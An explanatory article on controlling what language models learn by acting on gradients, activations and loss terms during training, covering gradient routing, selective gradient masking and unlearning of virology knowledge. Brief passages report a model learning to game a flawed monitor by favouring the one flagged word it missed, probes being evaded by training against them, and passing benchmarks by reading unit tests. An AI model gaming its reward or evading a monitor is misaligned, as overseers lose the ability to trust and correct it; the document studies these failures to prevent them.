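# Controlling what a neural network learns by intervening on its internals during training

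## What does it mean to intervene on a model's internals while it is training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a chosen measure of error, called the loss. Developers normally control what a network learns by choosing the training data and the loss. These choices do not determine how the network gets from input to output, or which of its parts comes to hold a given skill. Since about 2024, researchers have worked on controlling learning more directly, by also acting on the quantities the network computes internally while it trains. One aim is to make the network store knowledge of a subject, such as virology, in a part that the developer can later delete. Another is to train a chatbot on human ratings so that it becomes more helpful without also learning to flatter.

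### One training step

Most of this work concerns language models, which are trained on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each token from the ones before it.

A training step begins with the forward pass. The network takes in a batch of text and computes, layer by layer, a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are its activations. The loss then condenses the errors into one number, usually the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next:

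$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x^i$ for the token at position $i$, and $x^{<i}$ for the tokens before it. A correct token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the network assigned it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the network assigned it 0.01.

The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradient $\nabla L$, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter. To finish the step, an optimiser moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Training then continues with the next batch.

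One detail of the backward pass explains a good deal about the methods. Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $h = Wa$. The gradient for $W$ from one example is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\, a^{\top},$$

the error signal coming back times the activation that went in. If either factor is zero, the example contributes nothing to the update of $W$. A developer can therefore shield $W$ from an example by blocking the error signal on its way back or by zeroing the activation on its way forward. Adding a term to the loss does something broader, since it changes the error signal itself.

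### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in the form that most intervention methods assume. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into next-token probabilities.

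The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's residual stream to another's. An MLP layer processes each token position separately. It projects the residual stream onto a wider set of hidden units, or neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

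Attention heads and MLP hidden units only add to the residual stream, so a developer can set some of them to zero and the rest of the network still runs. Setting a part to zero is called ablation, and it makes removable parts practical. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP hidden units in each block of a small model for the material they meant to delete.

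The residual stream has no natural axes, because rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single coordinate. Researchers instead look for a concept direction, along which activations change when the concept is present. A common method is to take the average activation on examples that show the concept and subtract the average on examples that do not. Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept from the activations.

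### Pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning

Pretraining starts from random parameters and trains the model to predict tokens across a huge and varied body of text. Post-training follows, on data that is often orders of magnitude smaller and usually narrower. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but in examples of the behaviour the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring function gives each a reward, and the update makes answers with high rewards more likely.

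Many developers now insert a stage, confusingly called mid-training, between pretraining and post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, such as code and mathematics, with general text. For instance, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens richer in instructional and domain-specific material. Intervening *during training* instead means acting inside the training steps themselves, at any stage.

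The training stage matters when interpreting a result. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found signs that removal of information looks more robust when tested on facts learned in a short extra round of fine-tuning than on facts learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning need not touch the whole network. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and updates all of them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices beside it:

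$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, setting $r = 2$ gives about 49,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards restores it. Small add-ons like this are called adapters. A LoRA adapter is a removable part that holds whatever fine-tuning taught, but it is trained on every example in the same way, so it can't keep wanted lessons separate from unwanted ones.

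### Where an intervention can act

Suppose a developer wants a model without some capability. The data that teach the capability are called the forget set, and the data on which the model should still perform well are called the retain set. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) pretrained a small model on children's stories. The forget set was every story containing the word "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about a fifth of the data, and the retain set was the rest.

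Data filtering removes the forget set from the training data before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues used it to remove documents about biology relevant to weapons. Their two-stage filter flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, then used a classifier to decide which of those to drop. Their strictest version used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

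Post-hoc unlearning is applied to a model that has already been trained. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines its goal as removing the influence of the forget set without retraining from scratch, while preserving performance on the retain set. *Position* (2026) argues that the term should be used more narrowly, for methods that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Under that definition, the reference is a model trained on filtered data, and unlearning is an attempt to approximate it with less compute.

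Methods that intervene during training act on the gradients, the activations or the loss. Gradient routing, developed by Cloud and colleagues, leaves the forward pass unchanged and masks gradients according to the data, so that examples to be forgotten, such as stories about forests, update only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer ablates that part. Filtering would discard these examples, but gradient routing trains the model on them, so a copy that keeps the part also keeps the capability learned from them. Unlearning methods that remove pieces of a finished model must first find where the capability is located, which Cloud and colleagues consider very hard. Gradient routing avoids this search by fixing the location in advance.

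An intervention on the activations changes the forward pass. Let $z$ be the residual stream at some layer and $v$ a concept direction of length one. Steering replaces $z$ with $z + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Concept ablation replaces it with $z - (z \cdot v)\,v$, which removes the component along $v$. The backward pass then computes gradients for the altered network, so the same text produces different parameter updates. In preventative steering, the developer adds an unwanted trait's direction during training and leaves it out afterwards. The added direction already makes the trait likely, so there is little error left for the updates to reduce by building the trait into the parameters. Under concept ablation, the network cannot lower its loss by using $v$, because the component along $v$ is always zero.

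Both techniques keep every training example, which helps when an unwanted trait is spread thinly across useful data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as overconfidence in the responses to 5% of the prompts used to post-train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steering was more reliable against broad, diffuse traits than filtering out individual tokens. If steering works as intended, the model never learns the unwanted trait, so there is no need to remove the trait after training.

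The third option is to put the internal features into the loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the general form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary task loss, $\omega$ measures how far the model expresses an unwanted concept or bases its output on it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In reinforcement learning the same idea amounts to subtracting a probe's score from the reward. A penalty of this kind can reach problems for which no single example is to blame. Fel and colleagues cite sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which can emerge from a set of preference data as a whole. A filter has nothing to pick out there. The penalty also applies while the features are still forming, where unlearning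 has to work on features already in place. Its weakness is that the network trains against the very instrument that reads it, so the probe may stop registering a concept that persists in another form.

Penalties of this kind are used mostly in post-training, but loss terms on a model's internals can work at pretraining scale too. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a layer of human-readable concepts into an 8-billion-parameter model and kept the constraints on it through 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The constraints were meant to make the model legible and steerable, which is easier than permanently removing a capability.

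Developers can also combine the options. Shilov and colleagues mask gradients when the model trains on forget examples. When it trains on confirmed retain examples, they zero the removable part in the forward pass so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

### Why researchers want this

The most practical reason is that labels are incomplete. Filtering removes only what a person or program has recognised as harmful, and at the scale of pretraining, this is done by classifiers that use little compute. Shilov and colleagues point out that the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues has 98% recall at 44% precision, so it catches nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A higher threshold would keep more harmless text but also miss more hazardous text. Gradient routing tolerates missed labels better, because the network tends to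 learn unlabelled forget examples in the removable part too, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In reinforcement learning, gaps in the labels do more damage, because training can push the model towards behaviour that the labels miss. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, rewarded a small model for answering simple questions. They deliberately made the reward flawed by adding a bonus for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" on questions about colour. Their monitor, a program that flags misbehaviour, detected all of these words except "indeed". When they deducted reward from flagged answers, the model came to use "indeed" consistently. Their alternative uses the monitor only to decide which parameters an answer may update, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it.

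Even perfect labels would leave training underspecified, because several behaviours can fit the same data equally well. Fel and colleagues compare a model that passes a benchmark by solving the task with one that passes by reading the unit tests. Both may earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the honest solution. Similarly, if every waterbird in a set of photographs has water behind it, a classifier can get every picture right by recognising water, and no selection from those pictures will separate the bird from the background. Telling the two solutions apart requires either new data or looking at what the network computes internally.

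Suppressing knowledge after training has a poor record. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other facts from the same set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident. Filtering the training data is more robust, but it is expensive for a developer who wants to give different users different capabilities, because each combination of capabilities needs its own training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

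### A short history

Attempts to shape a network's internals predate today's language models. In adversarial representation learning, one network learns features, a second is trained to predict some piece of information from them, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Cloud and colleagues cite examples from 1992 onwards. In 2021 Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, in *DEMix Layers*, pretrained transformers in which every MLP layer was a set of separate experts, one for each of eight domains such as court opinions or medical papers. They showed that removing an expert restricts the model's access to that expert's domain. Each forward pass used only the expert for the domain at hand. Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, uses the whole network in the forward pass and separates the data only in the backward pass. Shilov and colleagues refined it in 2025. In 2026 Roland and colleagues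 scaled routed pretraining to models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Ward and colleagues used adapters to apply routing in the post-training of language models. Two methods that act on activations, preventative steering and concept ablation during fine-tuning, date from 2025. In 2026 Bhalla and colleagues, and then Fel and colleagues, brought these methods into common frameworks with rewards and penalties computed from internal features, and tested them mainly on models that had already finished pretraining.

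## How does gradient routing decide where something is learned?

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in October 2024 and tested it on networks ranging from a small image model to a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Those experiments show both how the method works and the problems that later versions tried to fix. Roland and colleagues report that their 2026 version gets results close to those of data filtering.

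Gradient routing is an alternative to penalties, which may only stop a capability from appearing on the data where they apply. Alex Turner, who supervised the work of Cloud and colleagues, described the approach in a short talk by saying, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

### The routed derivative

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph. Each node is a quantity that the network computes, such as a neuron's activation, and an edge runs from node $v$ to node $u$ if the network uses $v$ directly to compute $u$. The final node is the loss. At each node, the backward pass adds up the error signals from its outgoing edges.

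Gradient routing multiplies each of those signals by a weight, $\alpha$, which the developer chooses and which can differ from one training example to the next. For an example $z$, Cloud and colleagues define the routed derivative, marked with a tilde, as

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{child}(v)} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\;\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\;\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

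The sum runs over all nodes $u$ that take $v$ as a direct input, and the recursion starts from a derivative of 1 at the loss. If every $\alpha$ equals 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. If $\alpha$ is 0 on an edge, no error signal passes back along it, so the example doesn't update earlier parameters through that edge.

In a transformer, the residual stream carries error signals around every MLP neuron. Masking a neuron in layer 5 therefore prevents an example from updating the weights that feed that neuron, but the layers below still learn from the example.

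The weights can also take values other than 0 and 1. A weight between 0 and 1 slows learning, and a negative weight reverses it, moving the parameters behind the edge in the direction that increases the loss on that example. Ward and colleagues, who apply routing in reinforcement learning, use a weight of 2 to double the gradient to the removable part on examples their monitor flags, to make up for the updates they block elsewhere.

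A separate weight for every edge and every example would take an enormous amount of memory. In practice Cloud and colleagues sort the data into a few groups, such as forget and retain, and mask only the activations of a few layers. That adds one multiplication per masked activation, which is negligible next to the matrix multiplications the network performs anyway. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the method takes one line per layer:

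```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's activation, and `detach()` is a stop-gradient, which returns the same number but lets no gradient through. Suppose the activation is 3. With a mask of 1, the line gives 3 + 0 = 3 and the gradient passes as usual. With a mask of 0, it gives 0 + 3 = 3 and the gradient stops. With a mask of −0.75, it gives −2.25 + 5.25 = 3 and the gradient is multiplied by −0.75. The result is always 3, so the forward pass is unchanged.

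Because the whole network still runs, each part can build on features that another part has learned. The separate experts in Gururangan and colleagues' DEMix layers cannot do this, and each also learns from less data. Freezing most of a network during fine-tuning is a special case of gradient routing in which every example has the same mask.

### Two weights and one example

Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0, and its output is $w_1 + w_2$. The target is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, so the derivative with respect to either weight is $w_1 + w_2 - 1$, which is −1 at the start. At a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training raises both weights to 0.1, then to 0.18. They always receive the same update, so both end at 0.5. If the developer then deletes $w_2$, the output falls only to 0.5, so half of what the network learned remains.

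If we instead route the example to $w_2$, by putting a weight of 0 on the edge from $w_1$ to the output, $w_1$ stays at 0 while $w_2$ climbs to 0.1, then 0.19, and eventually 1. The trained network has the same output and zero loss as before, but deleting $w_2$ now returns the output to 0, its value before training.

Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the loss is the same for 0 and 1 as for 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent happens to reach 0.5 and 0.5, and the mask changes which pair it reaches. Large networks can arrange the same knowledge in far more ways with about the same loss.

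Negative weights make the results of deletion harder to interpret. Suppose the edge from $w_1$ has a weight of −0.75. Then $w_1$ falls by 0.75 for every 1 that $w_2$ rises, and training ends with $w_1$ at −3 and $w_2$ at 4. The output is again 1, but deleting $w_2$ leaves −3, which is further from the target than the untrained network's output was. So a high loss after deletion doesn't by itself show that knowledge is gone, because it can also mean that the developer removed one of two parts that were cancelling each other out.

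### Splitting an autoencoder

In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code, in this case 32 numbers per image, and then rebuilds the input from the code. They routed images of the digits 0–4 to the top 16 numbers and images of 5–9 to the bottom 16. An image of a 3 could therefore change how the encoder computed the top half of the code, but not the bottom half.

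They also added penalties to the loss. The important one was an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values in the code. It pushes each number towards zero unless the number improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. A smaller penalty discouraged correlation between the two halves. It helped but wasn't necessary.

The main decoder receives all 32 numbers, so its reconstructions can't show whether the split worked. The researchers tested the split with two extra decoders, which they call certificates. Each is trained to rebuild all ten digits from only one half of the code, and this training doesn't change the encoder. If a certificate can't learn to rebuild a 3 from the bottom half, that half contains little usable information about 3s.

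The table gives the average pixel error of the bottom-half certificate under several training set-ups, over 20 runs each.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| On 5–9 only, no routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
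| On 5–9 only, no routing, L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties together, the certificate rebuilt the digits 5–9 well but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0–4. Neither penalties alone nor routing alone separated the two groups of digits. With routing alone, the certificate failed on all ten digits, but it succeeded on all ten in a variant where each group had its own main decoder.

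Leaving examples out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a network lacks the features needed to handle them. When the autoencoder was trained only on 5–9, a certificate could still rebuild 0–4 from its code as accurately as the other digits, presumably because the strokes that make up a 5 or a 9 also serve for a 2 or a 3. Adding an L1 penalty to the filtering achieved most of the separation without any routing. The advantage of routing here is that the full network can still handle all ten digits.

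The researchers consider this separation "unnatural" for a network, and say that it required a specific set-up and heavy regularisation. They could reproduce it for most other groupings of the digits, and could also split the code into ten parts, but the pictures were usually less striking. They also tried the method with a standard image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Routing separated the classes there as well, but accuracy dropped significantly. Quick checks suggested that the routing caused the drop, not the L1 penalty.

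### California in a single number

In their first language-model experiment, the researchers targeted a single entry of the residual stream. They pretrained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on about 5.9 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California" (with a space in front), they masked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 on every residual-stream entry except the target. In those layers, the loss on that token could update only the weights that write to the target entry.

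Cloud and colleagues checked what was stored in the chosen entry by using the model's final matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They ranked the tokens by how closely their vectors lined up with that entry. "California" came first, followed by variants of the same word and then by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. Yosemite, Schwarzenegger and almonds were in the top 300. The researchers had routed none of these words. The list also contains some noise, such as "villain" and "688".

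The researchers could also use the entry to steer the model's output. Steering normally requires researchers to find, after training, a direction with a value for every dimension of the stream. Here they only had to add −30 to the entry after layer 10. Four of the five published steered samples discussed California or US states more generally, with sentences such as "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida". None of the unsteered samples mentioned California.

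The ranking and the samples are good evidence that a concept became concentrated where the researchers had routed the gradients for one of its words, but not that the rest of the stream was free of the concept. The autoencoder experiment used certificates to test for that kind of absence, and the California experiment had no equivalent test.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

To remove a capability, the developer has to delete the region after training and still have a working model. The procedure that Cloud and colleagues designed for this is called Expand, Route, Ablate:

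1. Expand: before training, add extra neurons with random weights to the MLPs of some chosen layers.
2. Route: pretrain the whole model from scratch. Retain tokens update everything as usual. On forget tokens, the new neurons learn at the normal rate, while the original neurons in the chosen layers learn more slowly, not at all, or in reverse.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

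The researchers routed gradients to MLP neurons because earlier research had suggested that transformers store facts there. When they routed to attention heads instead, ablation hurt performance on the retain set more.

For their detailed tests, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on the children's stories, with tree and forest stories as the forget set. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. Each word's mask depended on how typical the word was of the forget set. The word "tree" appears only in forget stories, so its weight on the original neurons was −0.75, the value that drove $w_1$ to −3 above. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in the rest, and its weight works out at about 0.27. The weight for "mom" was almost 1, so the word trained the model nearly as usual. The repair used 64 retain stories and rarely took more than two steps.

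Deleting neurons might harm any model, so the researchers also trained a control with the same extra neurons but ordinary gradients. Deleting those neurons barely changed the control's loss but considerably raised the routed model's loss on forget stories, so the effect came from the routing. The effect persisted when the researchers labelled only part of the forget set, and some of it remained after retraining on 64 forget stories, although filtering was more robust when labels were complete.

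Routing also made the model worse on the retain stories, roughly in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. In the published samples, a model trained without the forget stories continued the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree" fluently, but treated the oak as a shiny, bright character named Bob. The routed and ablated model responded with broken sentences. Its text about a girl called Lily was more coherent but was missing some words. Its broken text about the oak still mentioned squirrels on a branch and birds flying around, which suggests that some associations with trees survived outside the deleted neurons. There are only two samples per prompt, so this is weak evidence at best.

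### Virology in a larger model

The largest 2024 experiment applied the procedure to virology, a subject with real risks. Cloud and colleagues pretrained a 20-layer model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. To make sure the model saw some virology, they added about half of the WMDP-bio forget set, a collection of biology texts that unlearning researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

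For labels, the researchers simply picked 20 tokens, including "COVID", "RNA", "virus", "vaccine", "PCR" and "cell", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. The weight on the remaining neurons in those layers was −0.00000005, which is effectively zero.

After training, they ablated the 80 neurons in each layer. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, without letting the deleted neurons recover. Then they tried to restore the model's knowledge of virology by training for 20 steps on two texts from the WMDP-bio forget set, and recorded the lowest loss on held-out biology texts.

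| Held-out text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| WMDP-bio without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General text (FineWeb-Edu) | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Ablation alone raised the loss on general text by 1.939, which means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell to about a seventh of its previous value. The loss on the biology texts rose less, by 1.687. Judging by the middle column, the researchers had deleted something that the model needed for all text, and needed slightly less for virology than for everything else.

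This probably happened because general text had trained the 80 neurons along with the rest of the network. Every prediction had used them, and the other neurons had not been trained to work without them. Shilov and colleagues later zeroed the removable part on retain examples, which addresses this problem.

The evidence for removal is therefore that the model afterwards recovered less on biology texts than on general text. Its loss on general text returned to within 0.032 of the original value, which means the typical probability of the correct token was only about 3% lower than before. On the biology texts, the loss remained 0.182 above the original, which means that probability was about 17% lower. Most of this gap remained when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so ablation had not simply taught the model to avoid those words. Cloud and colleagues conclude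 that they robustly removed virology capabilities.

That is too strong for the evidence. The repair used about 4.2 million tokens of varied general text, while the attempt to restore virology used two documents repeatedly. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how little biology text the model had to recover from, and anyone seriously trying to restore the capability would collect more. Performance on specialised text might also lag behind performance on general text whenever a developer repairs a model with general text, regardless of what was deleted. Ruling this out would require putting an unrouted model through the same deletion and repair, or comparing with a model that had never trained on the virology. The researchers made both kinds of comparison for the 28-million-parameter model but not for this one. The experiment does establish that 20 crude labels were enough to make virology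 recover less well than general text under this treatment.

### Limits of the 2024 version

Cloud and colleagues list sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, as the first limitation of gradient routing. The results depend on which data the developer routes, which part of the network it is routed to and what weights the masks contain. In the language models, this sensitivity made it hard to remove the forget set without also hurting the retain set. The researchers compare choosing routes to choosing a network's architecture, which people do by intuition and small trial runs. For example, the region must be large enough for the material routed to it, and a split that goes against the way a network tends to learn may need strong regularisation. Bad choices are cheap to correct in a small model, but because they are made before pretraining, each failed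 attempt with a commercial-scale model would be very expensive.

Another weakness is that the language model experiments chose each token's mask without considering the surrounding words. A list that contains "virus" and "cell" also catches computer viruses and prison cells, and it misses any passage about growing a pathogen that uses none of the 20 words. The researchers found this naive strategy "surprisingly effective", but they expect some problems to need routes that depend on a whole passage. They consider how to choose data for localising a broad capability an open problem.

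They were also unsure what happens during routed training. They suspected an "internal tug of war", in which the original neurons learn to make the routed words less likely while the new neurons learn to make them more likely. As with the weights of −3 and 4, deleting one side would then raise the loss without removing much knowledge. Preliminary measurements on the story models were evidence against this. Compared with a model that had never trained on forget stories, the ablated models did worse on the forget words that the researchers had not routed, but better on the routed words. The result on the routed words eases the concern about a tug of war, but it is a poor result for a removal method, because the method had targeted those words most directly.

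Some capabilities may be impossible to separate. Vaccine development relies on much of the same biology as weapons development, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge. They claim only that routing could make this trade-off less severe. They also doubt that a developer could assign each of a large number of concepts to its own region without a high training loss. Their evidence in reinforcement learning came from a single toy gridworld.

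The masks covered only part of the network. In the 0.7-billion-parameter model, they applied to the MLPs in eight of the twenty layers, so the virology tokens still trained the attention layers and the other twelve MLPs normally. Even in those eight layers, masking a neuron's activation protects only the weights that feed the neuron. The weights that carry its output back to the residual stream still learn from the forget data. Shilov and colleagues later tested this version on a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. By the end of training, its losses on both biology and other subjects roughly matched those of a model trained on filtered data a fifth of the way through training.

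## How did later versions separate knowledge more cleanly?

The 2024 version of gradient routing had two faults. Some of what the network learned from the examples it was meant to forget was stored outside the removable part, and the rest of the network came to rely on that part, so deleting it harmed the network's performance in general. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues tried to fix both with stricter masks, aiming to remove one broad subject such as biology. Instead of masking gradients, a group led from Carnegie Mellon University switched on different neurons for different texts. By June 2026, they could use this method to remove what a model had learned from a single Wikipedia article. Both groups worked on pretraining.

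### Why deletion damages the rest of the network

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, showed how the reliance arises. They studied how language models can memorise repeated passages word for word, which is a problem for privacy and copyright. They pretrained a model of about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. Following Cloud and colleagues, they split the neurons of every MLP layer into two groups and masked the gradients, so that the repeated stories updated one group and all other stories updated the other.

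The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinarily trained model even before any deletion, because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, and this effect grew during training.

The cause is that the mask separates only the backward pass. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 1, and a memorisation neuron, which ordinary stories never update, happens to contribute 0.3. Training then pushes the other neurons to supply the missing 0.7. If the developer deletes the memorisation neuron, the output is 0.7 instead of 1. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. For a simplified linear network, they prove a lower bound on the gap between the model after deletion and a model that never saw the memorised example:

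$$\lVert f_{\text{deleted}}(x) - f_{\text{never}}(x) \rVert \;\ge\; N\,\eta\,(1-\eta)^{N}\,c^{2}\,\lVert x \rVert$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps since the memorisation neurons last changed, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two training examples. If some examples had nothing in common, $c$ would be zero and the bound would be uninformative, but natural texts nearly always overlap. The bound grows until $N$ reaches about $1/\eta$, or more than a thousand steps at typical learning rates.

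### Three kinds of data

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves some attention heads and MLP hidden units in every block, along with the weights into and out of them, as forget parameters. All other weights are retain parameters, normally including the embedding table, which maps tokens to vectors.

A classifier will be confident about some documents and unsure about others, so SGTM has a rule for each case:

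| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Gradients of retain parameters set to zero | Forget parameters |
| Labelled retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Normal | Retain parameters |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | Everything |

After training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero for good.

The rule for labelled retain data counters co-adaptation by switching off the removable part, so the remaining neurons learn to supply the whole 1 themselves. A small labelled sample is enough. The Wikipedia experiment below used a random 10% of the articles outside biology, and the model trained on the other 90% in the ordinary way, as unlabelled data. If some of that unlabelled text does contain biology, absorption tends to move that knowledge into the removable part anyway.

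### Masking parameters instead of activations

The 2024 version stopped the error signal at a neuron's activation, whereas SGTM lets the signal pass through the whole network and then discards the unwanted updates.

Suppose the residual stream holds a number $x$. A neuron reads it with weight $w_1 = 3$ and adds its result back with weight $w_2 = -1$. For simplicity, we leave out the nonlinear function, so the stream now holds $x - 3x = -2x$. Let $g$ be the error signal that arrives from the layers above, and suppose a forget example should not change this neuron.

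| | Gradient for $w_1$ | Gradient for $w_2$ | Signal passed down to $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $-gx$ | $3gx$ | $-2g$ |
| Activation masking | 0 | $3gx$ | $g$ |
| Parameter masking | 0 | 0 | $-2g$ |

Parameter masking avoids two problems with activation masking. Under activation masking, the forget example still updates $w_2$, because the error signal reaches $w_2$ before it reaches the mask. The mask also corrupts the error signal to the layers below, which receive only the part that travels along the residual stream. In this case that part has the wrong sign, so the removable neurons in those layers would learn to make the prediction worse.

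Masking parameter gradients is less flexible than masking activations in one respect. Activation masks can differ from token to token, as they did for "tree" and "bird" in the 2024 story models. Parameter gradients add up over a whole batch, so in the simplest implementation each batch holds only one kind of data, and the labels apply to whole documents. AdamW, the usual optimiser, also carries momentum over from earlier steps and can keep moving a weight whose current gradient is zero. Roland and colleagues therefore follow Shilov's group in running a separate optimiser for each set of parameters.

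*LACUNA* (2026) applies parameter masks to individual weights rather than whole neurons or heads, during continued pretraining of the open OLMo models. Each group of data, some of it containing personal information, updates its own randomly chosen 5% of the maskable weights, with no overlap between groups. This setup is meant to test post-hoc unlearning. Because researchers know where the information is stored, they can check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights.

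### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on data where they knew every label. They had a language model translate the TinyStories collection of children's stories into Spanish and pretrained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, a total of about 1.2 billion tokens. The Spanish stories were the forget set. They then hid the labels of some Spanish stories, as if a classifier had missed them, and compared SGTM with data filtering and with the 2024 version of gradient routing.

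SGTM beat the 2024 version at every error rate tested, with a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish. Filtering removed Spanish well only when the labels were complete. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish let through about 7 million tokens, enough to lower the Spanish loss sharply. With the same 1% missing, SGTM ended with nearly the same Spanish loss as a model trained on no Spanish, but it was worse at English, at about the level that the model trained on the filtered data had reached after 80% of its training.

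Two languages are easy to separate because they share few words and each story is in one or the other. Biology is harder to separate from other subjects because an article on a river or a famine may include some biology.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For the harder test, the researchers pretrained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens). The forget set consisted of articles whose top-scoring topic was biology according to Wikipedia's own classifier, and it made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each block, the forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units. They added no artificial label errors this time because a label for a whole article is already imprecise.

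SGTM was compared with two data filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology. Both filtered models ran for as many training steps as the others, so they trained on more of the remaining text.

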